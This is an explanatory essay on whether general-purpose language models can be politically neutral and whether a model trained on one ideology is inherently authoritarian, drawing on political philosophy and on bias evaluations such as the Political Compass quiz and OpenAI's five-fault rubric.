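# Can a general-purpose language model be politically neutral, and is a model trained on one ideology inherently authoritarian?

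## What do "neutral", "one ideology" and "authoritarian" mean when said of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer general-purpose models, which handle many unrelated tasks, including writing code, drafting letters, summarising the news and answering questions about immigration or taxes. A model's answers to political questions like these can favour one side, and a systematic tendency to do so is the model's slant. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and developers have since tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. However, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that it remains unclear how to define neutrality for a model.

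People also disagree about models that make no attempt at neutrality. Suppose a model answers every political question with fascist doctrine, and no user can talk it into anything else. Some people hold that this model is authoritarian in itself. Others say that it is a tool and has no politics. On this view, if a museum used the model in an exhibit on the 1930s and a ministry used it to produce propaganda, the only politics involved would be those of the museum and the ministry.

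Some writers extend the charge to AI in general. OSnews' *AI as a Fascist Artifact* quotes the essayist Jürgen Geuter, who describes AI as a machine for replacing truth with "what a tech elite wants it to be". A blog post in reply, flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, argues that the politics lie in who owns and operates a model, and cites models that anyone can run on a private computer. The claim that a model trained on one ideology is inherently authoritarian is narrower than Geuter's, so a person can reject his claim and still call a purely fascist chatbot authoritarian.

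### Where a political line can enter

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in text supplied by the developer. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned". From billions of sentences the model picks up grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in those sentences. A political slant can enter here, even if nobody intends it, because somebody decides which websites, newspapers and languages to include and which pages to throw out.

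Fine-tuning follows, using much less text, chosen more deliberately. Developers may write sample answers for the model to imitate, or have people score the model's own answers and train it to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI explained in 2023 that its reviewers worked from written guidelines covering a few categories of question, and that the model generalised from their ratings to other inputs. Political bias can therefore come from the guidelines, the sample answers, or the raters' own convictions on questions the guidelines leave open. Anthropic also uses a long written statement of values, *Claude's Constitution*, to train its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) remark that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's picture of itself. If that holds for politics, training a model to give a particular answer on one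 topic may also change its answers on others.

A model can also be given a political line after training. An operator, the business that builds a product on the model, can begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which the operator instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the reply OpenAI marks as correct begins with a flat no. Without the instruction, OpenAI recommends that the model say it has no opinion and can present several. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

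Finally, the operator can add a filter, a separate program that inspects questions or answers and blocks some of them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that use fixed lists and filters that use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. An operator can enforce a political line with a fixed list just by adding a dissident's name to it.

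A hard-coded line is a political position that the developer or operator fixes at any of these points and that the user cannot change. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a restriction in the weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) is present in every copy, while one in the surrounding service applies only to that provider's service. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model from the product around it. If a chatbot seems biased, the cause may therefore be in the weights or in the system prompt.

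### Neutrality of aim, of treatment and of effect

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", but "favoring" can mean several things. Political philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, sorts their answers by whether they ask for neutrality in the state's intentions, in the policy it adopts, or in the effects it can expect that policy to have. For a language model, the intentions are what the developer or operator means to achieve, the policy is how the model answers, and the effects are how those answers change readers' opinions.

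Neutrality of aim requires that nobody shapes the model in order to help one side. Neutrality of treatment requires the model to be equally ready to help both sides, to demand equal evidence from them, and to take equal care in saying whose opinion is whose. Neutrality of effect requires the model to leave readers' political opinions as they were. Patten's formula for effects is looser, because it lets a policy help one way of life so long as other policies offset the gain. A model that moved equal numbers of people left and right would satisfy Patten's formula but not the stricter requirement.

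Patten gives cases in which a policy is neutral in one sense but not in another. Legislators might establish a church with no view on whether its religion is true, only because they expect an official religion to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim is neutral between religions, but one church receives a privilege that the others lack. A tax of 15 per cent on the goods of one way of life and 25 per cent on those of its rival is unequal treatment even if it changes nobody's allegiance. A town might open a field to any team sport when most residents want softball and a handful want cricket. Both groups have the same right to the field, but the cricketers cannot raise a team.

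A company can make a chatbot treat political sides unequally without wanting to favor either one. For example, it might block jokes about the head of government but allow jokes about the leader of the opposition, purely to avoid trouble with regulators. A developer's good faith therefore doesn't establish that its model treats the sides equally. When OpenAI wrote in 2023 that political biases emerging from its training process were "bugs, not features", it was describing its intentions, and that description could be true even if the model's answers were very lopsided.

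OpenAI's sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy treats the two sides roughly equally but can fail to be neutral in effect. One paragraph covers the revenue and fairness that higher taxes might bring, the next covers lost investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence says that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic impact and values. A reader who supported the tax and had never heard of capital flight may come away opposed to it. If supporters learn more from the reply than opponents do, opinion moves against the tax even though no one has done anything unfair.

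Even the pass on treatment is debatable. The reply states as fact that the tax can raise significant revenue, but attributes the claim that it harms investment to "opponents". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which develops editorial standards for judging neutrality, lists asymmetric attribution among the subtler failures, along with false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims. Treating both sides equally means holding their claims to the same standard of evidence and reporting the results, which will sometimes differ.

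*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes a model that would be neutral in effect but not in treatment. Developers could train a model until conversations with it had essentially no influence on how people intend to vote. This would count every change of mind as an error, even one made for good reasons, so the model might hide crucial information, argue against the user or lie. It would keep opinions unchanged by treating whichever side had the better argument unfairly. Stray prefers to judge treatment, by asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, and accepts that an answer that meets this standard may be very persuasive.

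OpenAI's wording has shifted in the same direction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the Spec's defaults, a rule that could concern either the model's aim or its effect. The October 2025 version instead says "Don't have an agenda", and its examples of steering, selectively omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics, are faults in how the model treats viewpoints and topics. OpenAI now accepts persuasion on request. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, OpenAI wants the model to make the case for taxes.

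### One ideology

A one-ideology model is one that its makers deliberately train or instruct to speak from a single political doctrine. Slant alone is not enough. A general-purpose model may lean left on most questions through an accident of its training text, but nobody chose a doctrine for it, and it will usually write the opposing case when a user asks. OpenAI wants its models to comply even with a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader, while noting the millions of deaths. The system prompt against affirmative action does not make a one-ideology model either, because it fixes the answer on only one topic. In the clearest cases, the doctrine covers politics as a whole and the line is hard-coded. Actual products may fall anywhere in between.

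This definition doesn't require the doctrine to be a nasty one. The example of the fascist chatbot is therefore a little misleading, because readers can object both to its authoritarian doctrine and to its having only one doctrine. A model that speaks only from Quaker pacifism, or only from classical liberalism, is open to just the second objection. If having a single ideology makes a model authoritarian, then the Quaker model is authoritarian too. Readers who find that conclusion absurd were probably objecting to the chatbot's fascism.

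### Authoritarian attitudes, information control and power

"Authoritarian" is broader than "fascist", though people who argue about software often use the two interchangeably. Applied to a language model, it may describe attitudes in the model's output, such as support for submitting to authority, for aggression that authorities approve, and for enforcing convention. Psychologists measure these attitudes in people with standard scales.

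"Authoritarian" may instead describe something more specific than one-sidedness, namely information control, which means restricting or reshaping what people can learn or say in order to protect those in power. Liu and colleagues, drawing on political science about censorship in China, stress that this control is selective. Rulers can use some criticism, because it exposes corrupt officials and reveals grievances early. They have most reason to fear communication that helps people act together, since a person's willingness to join a protest depends on how many others seem likely to come. On this theory, a censor should care more about organising than about opinion, and so should restrict even a rally in support of the government, but should care much less about a rally in another country. The control doesn't have to be total, because making information troublesome to obtain already deters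 many people. A model can also exert it without refusing to answer, by responding to a sensitive question with the favoured political account.

Such control extends further with language models than with social media. A platform decides whether a user's post may circulate, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model's developer decides what the system will produce or help with at all, including ordinary drafting and translating. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who made the request sees a refusal.

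The third meaning concerns the power that a model serves: who owns it, who gives it instructions, and whom they rule. This is the meaning at issue when flyingpenguin says that the politics lie in ownership and operation. A translation model with no political content serves authoritarian power if the secret police use it to read letters. By contrast, a model that plays a dictator for a novelist expresses authoritarian attitudes but doesn't control anyone's information. An assistant can also be a tool of censorship without expressing such attitudes, for example if it politely changes the subject whenever a user mentions a particular massacre.

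A model can be partisan, taking one side in a contest that has others, without being authoritarian. A model that a small green party offers to its members under the party's own name fails neutrality of treatment completely. Yet it may express no fondness for obedience, conceal nothing that its users couldn't easily find elsewhere, and serve a party that has never held office. Stray describes openly partisan products of this kind as an update of media pluralism, the idea that the public can get balance from many outlets with different political lines. He doesn't object to partisan models, but he doubts that they are enough, partly because a system with a very large user base must still give reasonable answers to controversial questions that its designers didn't foresee. His remedy is a fair default. A model can also be even-handed between parties and still do what a censor would want, as when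 a state's model refuses to help with any demonstration, for or against the government.

### The claim as an argument

The claim that a one-ideology model is inherently authoritarian means that the label follows from what the model is, whoever runs it and whatever alternatives its users have. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. No language model is politically neutral.
2. A one-ideology model excludes other political views.
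3. Excluding other political views is authoritarian.
4. Harmless side uses do not alter this judgement.

Each premise can fail without the others, so each gets its own test in the sections below.

The conclusion would follow without Premise 1, but people use it to answer the defence that a model is only a tool. If every model takes sides, however, a one-ideology model may differ from an ordinary one only in degree, and the critic has to say where on that scale authoritarianism begins. The premise may also be true of models' effects but not of their developers' aims.

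Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the word "exclude", which can be read in two ways. A party pamphlet excludes rival views from its own pages, while a censor excludes them from what people can read anywhere. Premise 2 is close to true by definition in the pamphlet's sense, but premise 3 is most plausible in the censor's sense. The argument succeeds only if both premises are true in the same sense, and this looks like its weakest point.

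Premise 4 is meant to answer the objection that the fascist chatbot also corrects spelling. It assumes that a model has a main use by which to judge it. But the use its makers intended can differ from its main use in practice. For example, a ministry might commission a model for propaganda, but almost all of its users might be historians.

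## Could any language model be politically neutral, even in principle?

Fisher and colleagues argue that a language model cannot be politically neutral in theory or in practice, and that developers can only approximate neutrality. They give several reasons, some of which show only that neutrality is hard to achieve or verify. To show that neutrality is incoherent, an argument would have to establish that no answer could count as neutral, even if the developer had perfect data and unlimited time.

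One theoretical reason to doubt that a model could be neutral is that the same answer can look neutral from one cultural or ideological position and biased from another. There is also no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are themselves a position. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility. Finally, nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, since the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

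One technical obstacle to neutrality is that slant enters through the training text, the design of the algorithms, the people who rate answers, and the users. Another is that a model chooses its words partly at random, so it could be neutral on average and still give a biased reply.

### Disagreement between observers

People disagree about what is neutral. Stray points to the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people see even careful and balanced news stories as biased when the topic is controversial enough. He guesses that only 20 per cent of each side might approve of the best possible answer to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

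The disagreement may usually be milder than that. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 Americans stated their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated AI answers without knowing which model had written them. On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The most successful format gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent.

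If people who disagree about guns largely agree about which answers are good, neutrality isn't purely subjective. Their agreement doesn't prove that the answers were neutral, because two sides can share a blind spot about a third. Even where observers disagree, some of them may be wrong. Fans of both teams often think the referee is against them, but that doesn't make fair refereeing impossible in principle.

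The political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, so that nobody could tailor the rules to their own advantage. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes that a language model might reach impartiality in the opposite way, by representing many social identities without having one of its own, which might give it a "view from everywhere". The paper also raises the possibility that such a model would merely average its training text and repeat the standpoint of dominant institutions. That seems more likely, because the people who wrote most of the text on the internet are not a representative sample of humanity.

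### Slant from data, raters and chance

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, concludes, probably correctly, that nobody can build a model without biased human input. An early 2025 commentary in City Journal adds that trainers may bring in their guesses about what their employer expects.

However, biased inputs don't guarantee a biased output, because developers can measure a slant and train against it. Fisher and colleagues report that recent methods have reduced bias along specific dimensions. They call its complete removal an unsolved research challenge, which describes a hard problem but not an impossible one. The point about randomness is weaker still, because a random process can be fair even if each individual result favors one side, as with a coin toss.

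How hard it is to verify neutrality also depends on the kind of neutrality being tested. Fisher and colleagues consider neutrality of consequences and neutrality of intent, but not neutrality of treatment. A tester can check neutrality of treatment by reading a model's answers to matched requests from both sides, without knowing anyone's motives or tracking how readers vote.

The shopkeeper, though, can rely on an agreed definition of a kilogram. A developer correcting a model's political slant needs a neutral point to correct towards, and the most serious theoretical objections concern whether one exists.

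### Midpoints, silence and baselines

Fisher and colleagues take their argument about midpoints partly from Iwasa (2010), who asks in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* whether a state can be equally distant from what each of its citizens wants. Suppose citizen A wants −4 units of some good and citizen B wants 6. A state that supplies 1 unit is 5 away from each. If citizen C wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours C, and no other number is equally far from all three. With millions of citizens, the chance that such a number exists is almost zero. Iwasa notes that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are close in proportion, but the gap between the largest and the smallest would grow from 5 to 10.

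This argument applies better to states than to language models, because a state has to set one tax rate, but an answer can describe three tax rates and the reasons for each. The argument does apply when the user demands a single output, such as a yes or no or the name of a candidate, because a centrist answer then favours centrists.

Even a model that stays out of politics because it can't find a midpoint may not be neutral, by an argument the philosopher Joseph Raz makes in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Iwasa quotes at length. For Raz, a neutral party must be able to affect the fortunes of both sides, must help or hinder them equally, and must act as it does because the effect is equal. One of his examples is Uruguay, which had no relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both, but only one was short of it.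 If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start shipping the goods to the country in need to stay neutral. Yet most people would say that starting such shipments in the middle of a war breaks neutrality.

Raz concludes that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline from which we measure help and hindrance. In his view, there are always several baselines, they lead to conflicting conclusions, and there is no rational ground for preferring one. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the parties could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski's reply has some force for a chatbot, because a user who asks for help with a campaign leaflet can reasonably expect the same help an opponent would get. That expectation is a usable baseline for many requests.

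Of the arguments that neutrality is impossible, this one comes closest to showing that the idea is incoherent. Nobody could build a model that is neutral against every baseline at once. But once a developer specifies whom the model should be neutral between, and compared with what, the question of whether it is neutral has an answer, just as speed can be measured once a frame of reference is chosen.

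Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality is impossible but justify approximating it with Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life, and *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) likewise reports that he rejected such neutrality as neither possible nor desirable. On these readings, Raz is an awkward source to cite in support of approximation. The two positions can be reconciled if neutrality is measured against a fixed baseline, because a model can deviate from it to a greater or lesser degree. "Closer to neutral" has no meaning without such a baseline, so the approximations are defensible only if each comes with a statement of what it approximates.

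### Does neutrality already favour liberal values?

The remaining theoretical reason is that being neutral means valuing tolerance, which is itself taking a side. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who wrote that "there is no neutral justification for neutral political justification". Anyone who argues for neutral politics argues against the conceptions of politics held by theocrats and Stalinists. A chatbot that calmly sets out the arguments for and against blasphemy laws treats them as a matter on which decent people may differ, which a devout user might find more offensive than open disagreement.

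Perfectionists hold that a state may promote good ways of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they argue that valuable ways of life need political support and that strict neutrality would let some of them die out. They also think that defenders of neutrality value agreement too highly.

Rawls accepted neutrality of aim, which requires that the state do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook. He thought neutrality of effect was impracticable because any just constitution will encourage some ways of life and discourage others. For example, a religion that can survive only by using the state to suppress its rivals will disappear. Rawls considered such losses regrettable but not unjust. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas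 of the Good* (1988), he also rejected the charge that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism.

Rawls hoped instead for an overlapping consensus. As *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) explains, Christians, libertarians, Muslims and socialists might all endorse the same constitution, each for their own reasons. The consensus has a limit, however, because Rawls writes in *Public Reason Revisited* that public reason attacks no doctrine except where that doctrine is incompatible with public reason itself and with a democratic polity.

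Patten replies that neutrality does not need neutral foundations. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway purely to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral despite its partial motive. Patten justifies state neutrality as a way to give people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, and he admits that this is a particular liberal value. He therefore excludes from neutral treatment any outlook that would deny others the same opportunity. Someone with such an outlook who demanded neutral treatment would be claiming a right that they were trying to abolish.

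This reply succeeds, but the neutrality it defends is limited. A model built on Patten's principle can be neutral between a higher and a lower income tax, but not between holding elections and abolishing them. Perry is right that nobody can supply a neutrality that rests on no values. Fisher and colleagues concede much of this when they allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible if people accept the underlying values. Some perfectionists could agree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle under which the state stays neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank.

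It is less clear that a company owes its users the neutrality that a state owes its citizens. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* sets out the philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument for state neutrality, which starts from the premises that political power is coercive and that coercion needs a justification. A chatbot can't fine or imprison anyone, so the case for neutral models has to rest on something else. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* proposes trust, because people who disagree benefit from a source of information that they all believe. According to the encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political*, the kind of neutrality to demand depends on the values that justify it. If that value is trust, how a model visibly treats each side matters more than what its developer intended.

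### A model that never changes a vote

Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for a state, but a language model may be able to come close. In an early 2024 experiment that Stray describes, Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several models. The researchers asked the models to include their own subjective thoughts but didn't ask them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of every political orientation were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden.

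Stray's thought experiment about a model that leaves votes unchanged uses this measurement as the training signal. Developers would run the experiment repeatedly, adjusting the model each time to bring the shift closer to zero. The method resembles ordinary training on human ratings, and Stray expects it to work. But if a user learned during a conversation that her preferred candidate had lied about a criminal conviction, and began to waver, the model would score best by persuading her to keep supporting the candidate.

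Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics. To stop a robot from knocking things over, an engineer might penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. But this penalty applies to every change, including those people make, so it trains the robot to resist them too. If somebody moves a chair, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting it back.

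A developer who defines neutrality as leaving users' opinions unchanged could compare a user's final opinion with what she would have believed without the model, instead of with what she believed at the start. The model would then have no reason to undo what she learned from a newspaper, but it would still have to withhold any good argument she hadn't already heard, which is a strange requirement for a source of information. The developer could instead penalise only the net shift across users, so that converts to one party could offset converts to the other. But if the evidence on some issue favoured one side, the model would have to help the other side to make up the difference.

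A developer can define neutrality of effect and train a model for it. But the thought experiment shows that it is a bad target, because a model can hit it only by treating good arguments as something to avoid. The two-point shift towards Biden therefore isn't by itself evidence of bias. It was unfair if the models omitted important facts, but it may have been legitimate if they gave people sound reasons they hadn't heard before.

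### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques that bring models closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the models in use. For each technique, the table gives a slightly simplified version of their formal condition and lists which of five qualities they think it lacks: utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. M(x) is model M's answer to question x, y* is the answer the user wants, k is a threshold, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. b(i) describes the bias of an answer, and B(i) describes the bias of a model.

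| Technique | Condition | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x; K) ≈ M(x; L) | user agency |
| Reflective neutrality | user Uⱼ gets model Mⱼ | safety, fairness |
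| System transparency | Mᵢ together with B(i) | safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | safety, clarity |

Suppose that a user asks, "Should the United States have stricter gun laws?"

When a model refuses to answer, the user understands what happened but learns nothing. The model must also refuse evenly, because one that declined only to argue for gun rights would be biased overall. Refusal can also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

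Avoidance means giving related information instead of answering the question, such as saying that federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks. This is more useful than a refusal, but it can also be biased. Fisher and colleagues note that a model asked how much to spend on schools may seem to endorse the current share if it responds by stating that share. Similarly, stating the current gun law can suggest that the law should go no further.

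Under reasonable pluralism, the model presents every reasonable view. On gun control, it would report that supporters of stricter laws expect fewer deaths and that opponents stress self-defence and the constitutional right to bear arms. It is less clear whether it should also include people who would ban private guns altogether or repeal every gun law. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes stricter and looser standards. The strictest requires a view to survive new information and critical reflection, which would exclude many popular opinions. A looser one requires only that the view be consistent and responsive to the evidence its holders have. The loosest requires only that it come from a sincere search for meaning, which would admit astrology.

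Output transparency lets a model take a side if it labels the answer as biased. For example, it might answer yes to a question about gun control, then add that this is a contested judgement that favours gun control. The label helps users discount the answer, but the answer can still influence them.

Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, whether the user seems to live in rural Texas or in Boston. Current models sometimes answer the same question differently in different languages. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked who owns Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports more generally that models' political neutrality shifts with the prompting language. But consistency alone doesn't make a model neutral, since a model that gave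 every user the same fascist answer about guns would also meet this requirement.

In reflective neutrality, the model mirrors the user's own politics, so a hunter and a gun control campaigner each get an answer they like. Fisher and colleagues borrow the name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to them to stay neutral. The developer no longer imposes one slant on everybody, but users may hear less from the other side. This technique contradicts uniform neutrality because it measures neutrality by whether each user's opinions get the same support, rather than by whether users get the same answer. The contradiction illustrates Raz's point about baselines.

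System transparency means leaving the gun answer as it is and telling users about the model's general slant, for example by publishing its system prompt and its results on tests of political bias. People can then consider that slant when choosing a model. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence users' political decisions even when they know about the bias.

Finally, neutrality through diversity means balance across the models on the market. One model might argue for stricter laws and another against them, and users could compare the two or choose one. The formal condition is too weak because it requires only that the models' answers vary enough. Suppose we score answers from left to right, with the centre at zero. Five models at −1 and five at +1 have a variance of 1, while nine at −1 and one at +5 have a variance of 3.24, so the lopsided market meets the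 condition more easily than the balanced one. The condition also ignores how many people use each model.

### When one side has its facts wrong

Reasonable pluralism has another problem when one side relies on a false claim. If a model gives one paragraph to the evidence that humans are warming the climate and one to the case against it, it will mislead readers about how strong the evidence is on each side, even if every sentence is true. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so drawing equally on both could mean including more misinformation.

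The usual answer is that a model should report the evidence on questions of fact and be even-handed on questions of value. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* distinguishes the two when it includes the question of whether people favour carbon taxes but leaves out whether climate change is occurring. A party whose programme depends on a false claim will do worse under this rule. That violates neutrality of effect but is compatible with neutrality of treatment if the model checks the other party's claims just as strictly.

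Stray thinks a model should sometimes include the mistaken side even on plain matters of fact. He sees no need for it to hedge about the shape of the earth in an ordinary answer. But if the user believes the earth is flat, or if a serious policy debate came to depend on the question, he thinks the model should include the best flat-earth arguments and let them fail on their merits.

Sticking to true statements doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because somebody has to choose which ones to include. More than half of gun deaths in the United States are suicides, so a model that answers a question about guns with total gun deaths gives a different impression from one that reports only murders, even though both figures are correct.

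In some disputes, people don't agree on whether the question is one of fact. Whether a war is a genocide depends on evidence about what armies did and intended, but also on how to interpret a legal term that carries enormous moral weight. Looking up which country a disputed territory belongs to may not settle the question, because Google Maps draws some borders differently depending on where the user is. *Rawls on political liberalism* gives a hypothetical example in which one group regards fetal stem cells as nascent human beings and another regards them as useful organic compounds. Each group could accept every finding of biology and still think the other had made a factual mistake.

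Fisher and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their own experiment. They wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into questions of opinion, and decided that a good model should answer directly, without balancing viewpoints. GPT-4o did so in 64.6 per cent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with 75 per cent of a sample of its labels. By the researchers' standard, Claude was too cautious. But whether people have a right to something is a question of value, so by the usual rule Claude was correct to be even-handed. The researchers were in effect separating settled questions from contested ones, but people can still disagree about questions treated as settled. Saudi Arabia, for example, abstained when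 the United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948, partly because it objected to the right to change one's religion.

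## How can a model's neutrality be defined precisely and tested?

A developer who wants to make a model more neutral needs a way to measure its neutrality. The easiest way is to give the model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, presents 62 propositions, and for each one the respondent must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. A formula turns the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Maxim Lott gives chatbots the quiz every day and publishes their scores on the website Tracking AI.

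### What a political quiz measures

The quiz has no option for "it depends" and no room for arguments. A model that would normally answer a question about abortion with two fair paragraphs has to pick a side, which most users never ask it to do. A model that writes slanted essays could also look moderate by choosing the milder answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* similarly criticizes these tests for mostly leaving out open-ended answers, which are where neutrality matters to users.

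Scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the quiz, using 300 configurations that varied the language, the instructions, and the labels and order of the options, among other things. The researchers used the probability that a model assigned to each option, so random word choice did not affect the scores. Changing the language still often moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting a model write an answer in its own words before choosing an option also shifted its position systematically.

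Half a point is a small difference on a 20-point scale, and the larger models stayed in roughly the same region across languages. A quiz can probably distinguish a strongly left-wing model from a strongly right-wing one, but a single run with one set of instructions can't rank two models that are half a point apart.

The scoring formula is another problem. Its owners keep it secret, but Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting weights to the results. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Agreement moves the social score in one direction on 31 of those 43 propositions and in the other direction on 12, so a model that ignores the questions and gives the same answer every time still gets a political position. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly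 disagree", scores about +4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look fairly authoritarian.

The researchers removed this effect by averaging over four arrangements of the options and their labels. But a model that answers at random then lands in the centre, as the smallest Gemma model did. Its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction half the time, as random answers would. Judged only by its final position, it might have seemed the most neutral model in the study.

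A model can also reach the centre by giving mild answers. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of strong answers on economic questions fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. Its answers stayed mostly on the same side but became milder, which is enough to bring its score nearer to zero. Nobody has shown that a score of zero is neutral, either. The propositions have hardly changed since 2001, while the mainstream view on many of them has moved over time and differs between countries.

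These eight models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose answers may vary less when the wording changes. But the quiz's scoring flaws affect any model that takes it.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI built its own evaluation to better reflect what people ask in practice. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company took the topics from American party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is being invaded, and the charged liberal one includes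 a complaint about "racist border militarization".

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades every answer for five faults:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint on political grounds, for instance by putting the user's own words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer takes up the slant of the question and amplifies it.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
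- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer stresses one legitimate view over others when the user didn't ask for one side only.
- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a good reason under OpenAI's Model Spec.

The grader combines these into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to show what it wanted, and even those score above zero.

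The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, but charged questions produced a moderate amount. Biased answers usually presented opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user.

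The score doesn't measure which way a model leans, so a model that flattered every user's politics could get the same result as one that always argued for the left. The breakdown by question type helps a little, because charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That could reflect a leftward slant, or OpenAI's charged liberal questions could be more provocative.

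OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all answers show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers matters more to someone asking about an election, and it could be much higher, because the total includes answers about subjects like cooking and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred touched on politics, the estimate would allow up to 1 per cent of political answers to be biased.

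The evaluation covers text answers, mostly in American English. It excludes web search, where a model's choice of sources could also introduce a slant. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published scores on this test for any model after GPT-5.

### Anthropic's paired requests

An answer can be free of all five faults and still be part of a biased pattern. If a user asks for an essay in favour of gun control, OpenAI's rubric rightly doesn't penalise a one-sided essay, because that is what the user wanted. The bias becomes visible only when another user asks for an essay against gun control and the model writes just three weak bullet points.

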